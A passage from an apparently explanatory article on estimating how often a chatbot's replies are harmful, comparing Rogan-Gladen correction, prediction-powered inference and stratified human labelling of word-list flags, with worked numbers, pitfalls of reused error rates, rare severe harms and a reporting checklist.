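$$\text{estimate} = h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(q - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. If the error rates come from the same random sample, the Rogan-Gladen correction is also a special case, with λ = $1/(r+s-1)$. This allows a direct comparison of the methods. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the example, where the true value is 0.10% and people label 10,000 replies.

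| Method | Weight λ | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.6 | ±0.51 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original form | 1 | ±0.20 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.04 | ±0.06 points |
| Human labels only | 0 | ±0.06 points |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged replies | n/a | ±0.05 points |

The best weight for the word list is 0.04, so the evaluator should almost ignore the list's count. The list is most useful for choosing which replies people read. The last row assumes they read 760 flagged and 9,240 unflagged replies, so about 8% of the reading goes to the flagged replies, which are 1% of all replies.

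Prediction-powered inference would give more weight to a more precise list. If the list wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the method would need about 30% fewer labels than human reading alone. Short lists of unmistakable phrases are therefore better, at least for this purpose. An LLM judge with higher recall would help the audit even more, because it would leave fewer harmful replies unflagged.

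Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, combines these ideas. People label a sample, and the researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to be in it. Each text then gets a corrected score

$$\tilde{y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(y - g)$$

where *g* is the cheap prediction, *y* is the human label, π is the chance that a person reads the text, and *R* is 1 if someone did and 0 if not.

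Suppose *g* is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other, and people read one in ten flagged replies and one in a hundred unflagged ones. A false alarm scores 1 if nobody reads it and 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 if somebody does. Nine in ten go unread, so false alarms average 0. A missed harm scores 0 if nobody reads it and 100 if somebody does, which averages 1. The average score is right however bad the list is, as long as the researcher knows π, each reply's chance of being read, and it is never zero. In practice *g* comes from a model trained on the human labels, which would soon give little weight to a flag from this list.

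Egami and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 500 texts labelled for toxicity, which a language model classified correctly only 56.6% of the time. The share of toxic texts estimated from the model's labels alone was off by 34.8 points. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels removed the bias. But the typical error was still 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 using only the 100 human labels, so the model's labels added very little.

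Sometimes a regulator only needs to know whether harm is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of replies flagged, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In the paper's main illustration, the harm limit is 25%, and the method can work with 100 human labels. If the harm limit were 0.2% and people had labelled 10,000 harmless replies, the list in the example would have to flag fewer than about 0.91% of replies for a chatbot to pass. The list would flag about 1% of a harmless chatbot's replies, so that chatbot would usually fail.

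### Old labels and new replies

A corrected word count becomes a less reliable estimate of harm when the evaluator reuses last year's error rates or labelled sample after the chatbot or its users have changed.

| What changed | True share harmful | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference (original form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Harm halved | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
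| False-positive rate rose to 1.2% | 0.10% | 0.61% | 0.30% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the amount of harm changes, provided the error rates don't. Lee and colleagues prefer it for that reason, and they show that prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same mix of replies it is correcting. But a new topic or a new model can easily change the error rates, and then the Rogan-Gladen correction does much worse. The raw count rose by 19%, while the "corrected" figure rose sixfold.

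Borrowed error rates are just as misleading in a comparison between models. Fiedler used an LLM judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw ratings put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at about 15 points.

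Error rates can also differ within a single set of texts. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of harmless news comments that didn't contain the word "you", but 51% of those that used second-person words four or more times. This difference produced the false rise in toxicity in deeper replies. Correcting with one overall pair of error rates more than doubled the false trend, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. A constant false-positive rate cancels out when we compare two groups, so the correction only divides the difference between them by a number less than 1.

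Having people label more comments, chosen at random with known probabilities, did work. Yue and Vance used the model's scores to favor the comments most worth reading, much as in the audit above, and a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false trend. Applying this method to a deployed chatbot requires a fresh sample for each model version, language and period being compared.

### Rare severe harms and disputed labels

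Suppose ten of the 1,000 harmful replies are severe, for example because they encourage suicide. A random sample of 10,000 replies has less than a 10% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, people would need to read about 300,000 replies, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each.

No statistical correction can solve this problem. If the list catches severe cases at the same 40% rate, reading all 10,390 flagged replies would find about four. Reading them is well worth doing because someone can investigate each case found, but that count doesn't give the rate of severe cases, since nobody knows how many the list missed. User reports and searches aimed at one kind of harm may find more, but those cases aren't a random sample and can't be added to the estimate as if they were.

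Human labels also bring back the problem that started this section. If readers mistakenly call just 0.1% of harmless replies harmful, they add 999 false cases to the 1,000 real ones, and the labeled total is almost twice the true one. A second person can fix this by rereading every reply the first marked as harmful, since there won't be many.

Misses are harder to fix. In 80 conversations with the ordering agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues, one annotator found defects in 15 and another in 9, and they agreed on 8. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. A single annotator's count was too low, so any correction based on it would also have been too low.

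Sometimes two readers disagree about what counts as harm, and neither has made a mistake. These correction methods all treat the human label as the truth, which Egami and colleagues list among their method's limitations. If half of the raters think a chatbot should never discuss medication doses and half don't mind, there is no single prevalence of harm to estimate. An honest report would give one estimate for each definition.

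### What a published figure should report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use LLM judges. Most of it applies to word lists, which need a few more items:

- what the number counts (replies, words or conversations), over which period and languages, and whether the company left anything out
- the list and the matching rule, or a promise to publish a secret list once it is out of use
- whether the developer has used the same list to filter training data, block replies or choose between versions
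- the definition of harm that the human readers followed, how often they agreed, and whether they could see the flags
- how many flagged and unflagged replies people read, how they chose them, and how many they found harmful in each group
- the list's precision, recall and false-positive rate with margins of error, measured separately for each chatbot or period in a comparison
- the corrected estimate, the method behind it and its interval, including any negative value
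- severe cases as a separate count, with no rate unless the sample can support one

For the chatbot in the example, such a report could summarize its main results like this: "In October, 10,390 of 1,000,000 replies (1.04%) contained a listed term. Readers who could not see the flags judged 29 of 760 flagged replies harmful, and 6 of 9,240 unflagged ones. We estimate that 0.10% of replies were harmful, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.18%." Most of the interval's width comes from the six harmful replies that the word list missed.
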